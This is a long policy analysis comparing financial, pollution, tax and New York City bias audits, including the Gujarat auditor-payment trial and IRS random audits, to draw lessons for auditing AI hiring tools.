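The PCAOB must inspect firms every year if they audit at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. In 2025, its staff inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits. The most widely used measure is the share of reviewed audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially misstated.

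The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market, was lower, at 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34% and 33%. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

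A reader could take the Big Four's fall to 8% as proof that oversight works. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. EY fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%, and Kramer puts the odds of a drop as large as the last one happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. (He had an AI model do the calculation and checked it himself.)

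Those odds make chance an unlikely explanation for the better result in 2025 than in 2024, but the cause could be better auditing, softer inspection or a change in which audits the inspectors selected. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, also warns in its guidance *PCAOB Inspection Reports* against comparing rates between years, because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk.

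Kramer suspects that inspections have become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. The board's new chair and his chief of staff used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on a firm's challenge to its inspection findings. Firms have 30 days to object to a draft report, and the public does not learn what changed. Kramer concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process, but he finds it even more speculative to assume that all four firms improved so much at once.

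The law also keeps part of each inspection private. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) explains that it may publish criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to resolve them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may not hear about them in the meantime.

Inspecting auditors seems to improve their audits. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were mostly foreign. Another study found that PCAOB inspections pushed weaker auditors out of the market. But an overseer can lose its independence through its budget or appointments, just as an auditor can through fees.

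### The Gujarat trial

None of these results comes from an experiment. The best experimental evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial in Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator rarely checked their work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit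 of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

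- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

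Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare the two systems directly. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
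| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers that would pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, they reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checks found it. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

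In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. At least in Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, though some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with clients cannot stay impartial even if they try.

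About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the trial researchers' own network, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

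This pattern fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It cut off a plant's power or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where they were less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they believe the readings were genuine.

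### Parts that the trial could not separate

The trial cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every plant in the new system got all three. There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution jumped at that point in the new system but not in the old one. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because something else could have changed at the same time.

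Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors get more money but nobody checks them, they can keep it and go on inventing readings. Their figures support this, since the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but actually doing the work cost an estimated 26,000 more. Back-checks without random assignment would also be weak, because clients would still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment without an adequate fixed fee would leave auditors with too little money to take measurements.

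Gujarat later adopted only some parts of the trial's design, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but implementation waited until January 2015 because the court that had ordered the audits had to agree. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, and the plants pay a fixed fee. By 2019 the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials were reviewing the reports themselves. Nobody has tested this combination. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but kept their rules, under which plants certify their own compliance.

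The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, based mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the system, since auditors and back-checkers could eventually learn to collude.

### What Raji and colleagues conclude for AI

Raji and colleagues' main recommendation, which draws on the Gujarat trial, is that a company should ideally neither select nor directly pay its auditor. They describe the trial's pool as government money, but the trial's researchers had raised the funds themselves, so the trial did not show that a state would pay for such a pool. They propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that auditors be paid through a central fund. They also want an oversight board for AI audits, modeled on the PCAOB, that could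 discipline auditors, decide whether companies must rotate them, and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. Their examples come from the hiring industry. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, commissioned an audit in which the auditor reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also made readers sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see the report. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped to frame the questions its auditors would ask in a "cooperative audit".

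They would also put audit results in a register, at least in summary, so that a vendor could not hide an unfavourable report. This would help prevent opinion shopping if auditors had to register every audit they began. A register of finished reports would not show which auditors a vendor had consulted and turned away.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that they selected evidence from many fields and that the safeguards may depend on one another. The Gujarat trial supports the second point.

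### How far the lessons transfer

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney and expect similar results. Checking an AI auditor the same way requires a measurement that someone else can repeat. For the hiring tool, a back-checker could run a secret set of applications through it and compare the shortlisting rates with the auditor's. If the legal limit on the gap between men and women were three points, a regulator could also look for a suspicious number of reports with gaps of 2.8 or 2.9 points. Neither check would work well if the auditor only had to judge whether a chatbot is "safe".

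A back-checker also needs the same version of the system that the auditor tested. In Gujarat, the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit, and a plant's pollution does not usually change drastically in that time. A vendor might release two new versions of the hiring tool in ten days, so a difference between the two results could come from either a dishonest auditor or a new model. A stored copy of the audited version would again solve this problem, if the back-checker could verify that it was genuine.

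Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. Raji and colleagues observe that AI auditing had no settled rules in 2022 about who was qualified. If only three firms can examine a certain kind of model and two of them already advise its developer, only one is left to assign. Financial auditing has this problem too. A large company that wants a Big Four firm may find that one is its current auditor and two others sell it services that the law forbids an auditor to provide.

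Auditors paid from a pool would still depend on the developer for access to a private AI model, whereas anyone with a sampling kit and permission to enter can measure what comes out of a chimney. Raji and colleagues consider poor access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They cite social scientists who worked with Facebook and received data that was late, incomplete and lacked a usable explanation of its contents.

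Auditors can also come to depend on developers for computing power, because thorough tests of a large model can be expensive. A developer that provides it for free is in effect paying part of the auditor's fee, and can cut this support after an unfavorable finding. A central fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries, and a regulator would have to set the terms of access. Raji and colleagues cite a partial precedent in the US government's tests of face-recognition software, where companies let testers use their systems through an interface without sharing the code.

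Staff can also move between auditors and AI developers. Someone who can find faults in a large model has skills that its developer wants to hire, probably at a higher salary, and may not want to offend a future employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off rule covers only a few senior positions at the client and lasts only one year. A stricter rule for AI auditors could cover every evaluator who worked on an audit, but skilled people might avoid auditing if the restriction lasted too long. Overseers have the same problem, as the former EY staff at the PCAOB and SEC show, but a regulator that hires nobody from the industry may not understand what it is inspecting.

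### The case for client-paid audits

When the audited company pays, taxpayers do not have to fund the audit of every product, and the number of auditors can grow with demand. Public agencies often cannot keep up. Gujarat's regulator did not have enough staff to inspect all of the about 20,000 plants it was responsible for, which is partly why the court brought in private auditors. Raji and colleagues likewise doubt that government agencies will soon have the capacity to audit AI on their own.

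A company can also hire an auditor who already understands its kind of system, and can do so as soon as a new version is ready. A regulator that assigns auditors may take weeks to find one, and may choose someone who has never seen a similar product. If a vendor updates its tool every month, a slow audit could easily describe a version that is no longer in use.

Auditors also have a reputation to protect, since a firm that approves fraudulent accounts may lose other clients. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect this incentive to be stronger in markets with a few large firms. But it did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving fraudulent accounts, and it deters bad audits only if somebody eventually discovers them. Investors often do when a company runs out of money, but a rejected job applicant may never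 learn that the hiring tool was biased.

Most of these advantages remain if the company pays for the audit but does not choose the auditor. Gujarat's plants now pay a fixed fee, and software picks the auditor. Under a similar rule for the hiring tool, the vendor could pay a set price and a public body could pick from a list of accredited auditors. The vendor could object only on stated grounds, such as an auditor's ties to a competitor. The process would be somewhat slower for the vendor, and the auditor would know less at the start. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings, where learning a client's affairs takes a lot of work. The same auditor could then audit several versions of the tool.

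## The tax audit: a public examiner, a selected sample and no certificate

Tax audits go further than Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors, because the examiner works for the state and the taxpayer neither chooses nor pays them. In the United States, people are responsible for working out what they owe and filing a return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, accepts most returns as filed and audits a few. Nobody receives a certificate, whether or not the IRS examined their return.

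The audit criteria are the tax laws. The public pays IRS examiners through the federal budget, and two public watchdogs, described below, check the agency's work. An examiner is independent of the taxpayer but works for the agency that collects the tax, so the taxpayer needs a way to challenge the result.

### From the return to the audit

An IRS computer scores each return based on the agency's past experience with similar returns. According to the IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process*, one score rates the potential for a change to the return and another rates the potential for unreported income. Staff then screen the highest-scoring returns, choose some for audit and mark the items that most need review. Examiners also pick returns because they conflict with an employer's or bank's records, or because the taxpayer's business partner is under audit.

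The IRS audited about 0.3% of individual returns for the 2021 tax year, according to its yearly Data Book. The rate was 0.2% for people with incomes between $50,000 and $200,000 and 6.6% for those with incomes of $10 million or more. The audit rate for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets was 36%.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed audits of returns filed in 2015 and found that the highest-scoring returns in most classes did not necessarily lead to higher tax assessments. A return can be very likely to contain an error even if the error is small.

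The Internal Revenue Manual, the IRS's instructions to its staff, makes the procedure more uniform. In it, the IRS tells managers to consider factors such as protecting revenue and the burden on taxpayers when they decide how many returns each programme should audit. The manual also places case selection under internal controls designed for fairness and integrity. Examiners can use published guides to particular issues.

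Suppose a self-employed decorator deducts $9,000 for a van. The examiner writes to ask for specific documents, such as receipts, that support the deduction. If he doesn't reply by the deadline, the examiner finishes the audit without him and sends a report with proposed changes. The burden of proof is mostly on the taxpayer, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool may have to decide who bears it.

The IRS lists three audit outcomes. "No change" means the decorator supported every item under review. "Agreed" means he accepts the proposed changes. "Disagreed" means he does not, and he can then ask to meet a manager, try mediation or appeal within the agency. Once he receives a notice of deficiency, he has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court.

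The law requires taxpayers to keep the records that support a return for at least three years after filing. The IRS generally has the same three years to assess more tax. An examiner who finds a substantial error may add earlier years, but usually goes back no more than six.

A "no change" result covers only the items the examiner reviewed on one year's return. If the decorator buys a second van the next year, the old result does not support the new deduction. A tax audit therefore has no expiry date, though the state has a limited time to reopen the year. Large and international companies can settle some questions with the IRS before they file, which is the closest the system comes to advance approval.

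### Why some audits are random

Examiners who audited only suspicious returns would learn little about the others. If they audited only people with large travel expenses and found errors in 60% of the returns, they could not tell whether large travel expenses were a warning sign, because errors might be just as common among people who claim none. They would also miss any new way of cheating that their formula does not flag.

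The IRS therefore audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program. It uses the results to set the norms against which it compares everyone's returns and to estimate part of the tax gap, the tax that people owe but do not pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the average annual gap for 2014 to 2016 at $496 billion, about 15% of the tax owed.

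The chance of selection depends on characteristics such as self-employment. If the IRS samples self-employed people at ten times the rate of employees, it can count each self-employed person's return a tenth as much as an employee's when it estimates the national total. This gives the IRS enough returns from self-employed people for a useful estimate without exaggerating their share of the population.

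Random audits are expensive for the agency and unpleasant for honest people, who have to defend their returns even though nobody suspected them. An agency that dropped random audits would recover more money at first, but its scores would gradually go out of date.

### The deterrence sum

An audit can also influence people who never have one. Suppose the decorator could hide income and save $1,000 in tax. Assume that an audit would always find it and that he would then have to pay the $1,000 plus a penalty of 75%. If nobody audits him, he gains $1,000. If somebody does, he ends up $750 worse off than if he had been honest. With an audit probability of p, his average gain is:

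1,000 × (1 − p) − 750 × p = 1,000 − 1,750 × p

Cheating pays on average if p is below about 57%. The table applies this calculation to some of the 2021 audit rates and to an assumed 90% chance of discovery.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Average gain from hiding $1,000 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual return | 0.3% | $995 |
| Income of $10 million or more | 6.6% | $885 |
| Corporation with $20 billion or more in assets | 35.9% | $372 |
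| Income that somebody else also reports | 90% (assumed) | −$575 |

At an audit rate of 0.3%, the penalty would have to be about 332 times the hidden tax to remove the gain from cheating. A decorator who cheated every year for 20 years would have only a 6% chance of being audited. This calculation ignores interest, criminal prosecution and the higher audit rate for suspicious returns, but it predicts far more cheating than a 15% tax gap implies.

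Honesty probably explains part of the difference, and another part is that most people cannot hide most of their income. Employers report wages to the IRS, and banks report interest. The IRS received about 4.5 billion of these information returns in the 2025 fiscal year, and its computers match them with people's own returns. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the agency closed 987,460 cases of mismatched income that year, about twice its 497,621 audits.

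### The Danish experiment

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a field experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers to separate the effect of audits from that of third-party reporting. In the first year, examiners thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly selected people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

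The first year's audits measured tax evasion, which was close to zero for income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer had reported. Since third parties reported most income, overall evasion was modest.

The second year measured deterrence. People who had been audited reported more of their own income afterwards, and so did people who received a threatening letter. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that third parties had reported, since almost nobody was hiding it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups caused these effects.

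Kleven and colleagues also looked at points in the tax schedule where the rate jumps. Higher rates led to more evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with the effect on legal tax avoidance. They argue that the standard model of a rational cheat can explain all these results if it distinguishes income that others report from income that only the taxpayer reports. It is fairly clear that people are mostly unable to cheat on wages. For self-reported income, the letters show that fear of an audit affects what people report.

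The experiment covers one country where third-party reporting was already extensive. Its results may not apply to places where many people are paid in cash.

### Who gets picked

A public examiner can still be unfair in choosing whom to audit. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) summarizes a study by the institute's own staff and others of 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits for 2014. Tax returns do not ask about race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then checked the method against voter records from North Carolina. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as everyone else.

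Most of the gap came from audits by post, and the largest part was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants, so a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant. The gap persisted among men and women, married and single people, and people with and without children.

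The researchers did not have the IRS's secret selection formula, so they tested possible explanations on nearly 72,000 randomly chosen returns that examiners had checked line by line. If the IRS had known who owed the most unpaid tax and audited them, it would have audited more non-Black than Black taxpayers. A model that predicted how much tax was unpaid came close to that result. A model that predicted only whether someone had underpaid by at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers, as the IRS had done.

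Black taxpayers have lower incomes on average, so they have less opportunity to hide large sums. An agency looking for any error will therefore audit different people from one looking for the most money. A simulated policy that concentrated on overclaimed benefits and ignored other unpaid tax also produced a disparity close to the real one.

Cost also mattered, because auditing a claimant without business income cost about $29, compared with $385 for one with such income, and Black taxpayers were 20% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The researchers still found a gap after allowing for this. They think IRS staff probably did not intend the gap, and that the agency could reduce it without necessarily losing revenue.

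It is hard to tell whether the disparity has narrowed, because the IRS does not publish audit rates by race. Its Data Book gives rates for people claiming the credit, which fell from 1.1% for tax year 2017 to 0.7% for 2021. But the rate for all individuals fell too, so in both years claimants were about 2.2 times as likely as the average filer to be audited. Most people filed their 2022 returns after the study came out, but the audit figures for that year are still incomplete.

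In the 2024 fiscal year, the IRS adopted an explicit strategy of auditing more high-income people, one of the changes the study would support. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that new audits of people with incomes above $400,000 then fell from about 58,000 to 43,000 in 2025. The IRS has also tried an AI method for choosing whom to audit, and GAO criticised the agency for not documenting key parts of it, which would make it hard for an outsider to check the model for the same disparity.

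### Random inspection of machine-learning systems

A regulator could inspect hiring tools in a similar way. Every vendor would file a yearly return stating which versions it had in service, what employers used them for and what its bias tests found. Inspectors would check a random sample, along with the tools that looked most suspicious. They would work for the state, so a vendor could not replace them with more lenient ones.

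Suppose 2,000 tools are on the register, and inspectors examine 200 at random and find serious faults in 30. The regulator could then estimate that between about 10% and 20% of all registered tools have serious faults. Audits that vendors commission could not provide such an estimate, because careful vendors may be more likely to order them.

The deterrence calculation for tax audits also applies to audits of machine-learning systems. Suppose a vendor can save $50,000 by skipping its bias tests. With a 10% chance of inspection, the fine must exceed $500,000 to make skipping them unprofitable. If inspectors detect only half of the skipped tests, the fine must exceed $1 million. At the IRS's audit rate of 0.3%, even with perfect detection, it must exceed about $16.7 million, which would bankrupt many vendors. Raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds little deterrence, so more inspections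 would deter small vendors better than higher penalties.

If inspectors chose suspicious tools, they would face the question that the Stanford researchers raised about taxes, which is whether to look for any violation or for the most harm. Looking for any violation would probably lead them to many small vendors with poor paperwork. To find the most people harmed, they would visit the few vendors that process millions of applications.

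Wood and Grose, in *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, give three reasons for choosing audit targets at random: it is fair, it encourages compliance and it shows whether a policy works. They write about government regulation in general, and their main example is the US Federal Election Commission. After the 1976 elections, the commission audited the campaigns for a randomly chosen 10% of seats in the House of Representatives, and 43% of the audits uncovered violations.

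The commission did not release the list of seats it had drawn, so voters could take an audit as a sign of wrongdoing. Members of Congress controlled the commission's budget. They objected, and the programme lost its funding. Wood and Grose think the secrecy may have contributed. California's campaign-finance regulator holds its draws in public and lists the results online. A vendor under random inspection would also worry that its customers would take the inspection as a sign of wrongdoing, and a public draw would help.

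Secret draws also invite suspicion. James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders who had clashed with Donald Trump, were both picked for rare random tax audits within two years of each other. *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a post on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, puts the odds of selection at 1 in 20,000 to 30,000. The post doesn't claim that anyone rigged the draw, but points out that outsiders cannot check.

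He proposes that the agency first publish a numbered list and the program that will pick from it, and name a source of random numbers that nobody can control or predict, such as a future lottery result. After the lottery, anyone could run the program and get the same selection. Taxpayers' identities have to stay secret, which makes his full design much more complicated and lets the agency leave someone off the list unnoticed. A public register of hiring tools would avoid most of that difficulty, since competitors and employers could spot a missing tool.

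Neither Wood and Grose nor the blog post discusses AI, so applying their ideas to hiring tools is an extrapolation. The tax comparison is also weaker in some places than in others.

### Logs as third-party reports

Kleven and colleagues' results suggest that inspectors would gain a lot from records the vendor does not control. The vendor's own log is closer to the decorator's accounts than to a bank's report, but the employers who use the tool have their own records. If the vendor reported 10,000 applications for the year and its customers' records added up to 11,400, a computer could flag the difference without an inspector opening a file.

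An employer usually has little reason to understate wages to the tax authority, because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. But an employer that used a biased hiring tool may be liable for discrimination, and might want to hide the same evidence as the vendor. A cloud company that hosts the model could be a better source on which version was running and when. It has no direct interest in who gets shortlisted, although the vendor is its customer.

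A tax authority can compare a taxpayer's figure for interest with the bank's report, which gives the actual interest. Matching against a tool's log can confirm that a decision happened, but not that it was right, because the log doesn't show whether the applicant was qualified. Inspectors could therefore use matching for versions, dates and numbers of applicants, and spend their own time on bias tests and training data.

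### Capacity, expertise and the missing return

Limited capacity is a serious obstacle even for an established agency. IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, put the resulting fall in new individual audits at 30%, though the rounded counts that Taxgirl quotes imply about 21%.

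A regulator of AI would probably start with far fewer people than the IRS has. It might then come to favour whatever is cheap to inspect, as the IRS did with $29 audits by post. Better software for choosing targets would not solve the shortage of staff. In a FedScoop article, an IRS official says the agency might shelve an AI model that flags returns because it may lack the staff to audit them.

Building expertise is harder than drawing up a list of audit targets. Tax examiners can draw on long experience of particular trades and deductions, while AI inspectors would need to write guides to systems that change every few months. Their agency would also compete with developers for staff. The IRS itself lost AI specialists in 2025, including three directors who supported its use of the technology and resigned in May, according to FedScoop's account of a GAO report.

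The third obstacle is that AI vendors file nothing equivalent to a tax return. A tax examiner starts with a signed, standard form that covers a closed year, and detailed law defines nearly every line of it. Without such a statement, a regulator has no list to sample from and no claim to test.

A law could require vendors to file a return. At first, the return could cover only facts that are easy to define, such as the number of applicants, the shortlisting rates and the date of each release. It would resemble New York City's yearly bias audit, except that vendors would prepare the returns themselves and the state would check only some of them. Each return would have to cover every version in service during the year, and the law could require vendors to keep a copy of each version, just as taxpayers must keep their records.

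## New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The City Council set this requirement in *Local Law 144* (2021), and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

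The law requires all auditors of hiring tools to use the same formula, while audits of most other machine-learning systems have no required formula. Employers and auditors still choose much of what goes into the hiring formula.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached in another way.

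An employer that counts the tool's score for 50% and an interview for 30% therefore falls under the law, but one that counts them equally does not. This means the same software can need an audit at one firm but not at another. Each employer judges for itself how heavily it relies on the score, and outsiders can hardly check how much the score influenced a recruiter. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the public comments, which concluded that industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

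The job must also be linked to a New York office. The law does not cover tools that search for people who have not yet applied.

### The impact ratio

For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

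Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the hiring tool, which shortlists 200 of the men and 160 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot pass or fail the audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

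Some tools only produce scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss disparities at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the interview rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the required metrics for not representing how employers use the tools.

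The ratio for a small group can change a lot if the tool selects one more person. DCWP's rule includes an example audit with about 2,600 applicants, in which the only ratio below 0.80 is the 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 out of 17 of them, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The auditor could also leave that ratio out, because the rule permits this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary would still have to justify the omission and show the group's size and selection rate.

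Even with larger groups, a ratio is an estimate. If a tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.80, but sampling error alone leaves a plausible range from about 0.66 to 0.97. The rule does not require auditors to publish such a range.

### Who may audit

DCWP's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for or hold a significant financial interest in the vendor or an employer that uses the tool.

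American law demands much more of financial auditors. Under the city's rule, an evaluator could join the vendor's staff the day after finishing the audit, since there is no cooling-off period. The rule also doesn't require auditors to rotate, and it allows them to sell the vendor advice on other products. The vendor may choose the auditor, although the employer is still responsible for making sure an audit took place. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so anyone who meets the definition can do the audits.

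An auditor has little to gain from being more independent than the law requires. An auditor who turned down consulting work to stay independent would lose that income to a competitor, and the published summary would look the same.

### When the tool changes within the year

Suppose the auditor finishes on 1 February and reports a ratio of 0.80, and the vendor updates the tool on 1 March. The new version still shortlists 20% of men but 14% of women, so the ratio is now 0.70. The audit on the employer's website still shows 0.80, and the employer may rely on it until the end of the following January.

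Neither the law nor DCWP's rule and guidance mentions updates or retraining. The only time limit is one year from the date of the audit. Because the law requires an audit of "such tool", a lawyer could argue that a thoroughly rebuilt product is no longer the tool that was audited, but none of these documents defines how much change that would take. Nobody has to publish a version number. Employers must publish the tool's "distribution date", but DCWP defines this as the day the employer began using the tool, so an ordinary update probably doesn't change it.

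The law handles a change of use no better. Employers that hire for different kinds of job can share an audit, and DCWP does not require the data to come from similar positions. A hospital that has never used the tool could rely on an audit based entirely on warehouse job applications.

The employer might not notice the fall to 0.70 either. If 1,000 women apply before the update and 1,000 after, the tool shortlists 160 and then 140. Even if the tool had not changed, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more about one time in five. With 10,000 women in each period, a drop from 16% to 14% would almost certainly be real. The vendor can see applications to all its customers, so it is much better placed to detect the change than any one employer, but the law puts the duty on the employer.

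Other laws cover part of this gap. In December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that an employer may be liable for such an effect unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory method would work. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. These laws apply to whichever version of a tool is in use, including after an update. But they produce no yearly figures, and a rejected applicant needs some evidence before bringing a claim.

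### One formula, several correct answers

The next yearly audit may not reveal a change to the tool, because the rule does not require auditors to separate one version's records from another's. Auditors must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real decisions, if there are enough of them. They can take those records from one employer or several, and from any period, if the summary explains the choice.

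The table shows three ways the rule allows the employer to do its new audit a year after the update. It assumes equal numbers of applicants in every year and at every employer, and a constant selection rate of 20% for men.

| Data in the audit | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own decisions since the update | 14.0% | 0.70 |
| The employer's own decisions over three years, two of them before the update | 15.3% | 0.77 |
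| Decisions at ten employers, nine of which shortlist 19% of women | 18.5% | 0.93 |

The last figure is quite accurate for the ten employers together, but it is of little use for judging the one whose applicants face a ratio of 0.70. That employer may rely on the figure as long as it gave the auditor its own records. Gerchick and colleagues found that this kind of opaque pooling was a common weakness of the published audits.

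Applicants who do not state their sex or race make the result even less certain. The auditor must report how many there were and leave them out of the ratios. Suppose another 250 men and 250 women had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had shortlisted 50 of those men and 25 of those women. The published ratio would be 0.80, but the ratio for all applicants would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule if the audits took account of people with missing data. The Stanford researchers who studied tax audits had a similar gap in their data and estimated race from names and neighbourhoods. DCWP does not let bias auditors do this, which avoids wrong guesses about individuals but keeps applicants with missing data out of the ratios.

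If there is too little data from real decisions, the auditor may use test data instead. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices", and no standard for how much real data is enough. An auditor could write or buy 500 artificial applications and would only have to describe in the summary where they came from.

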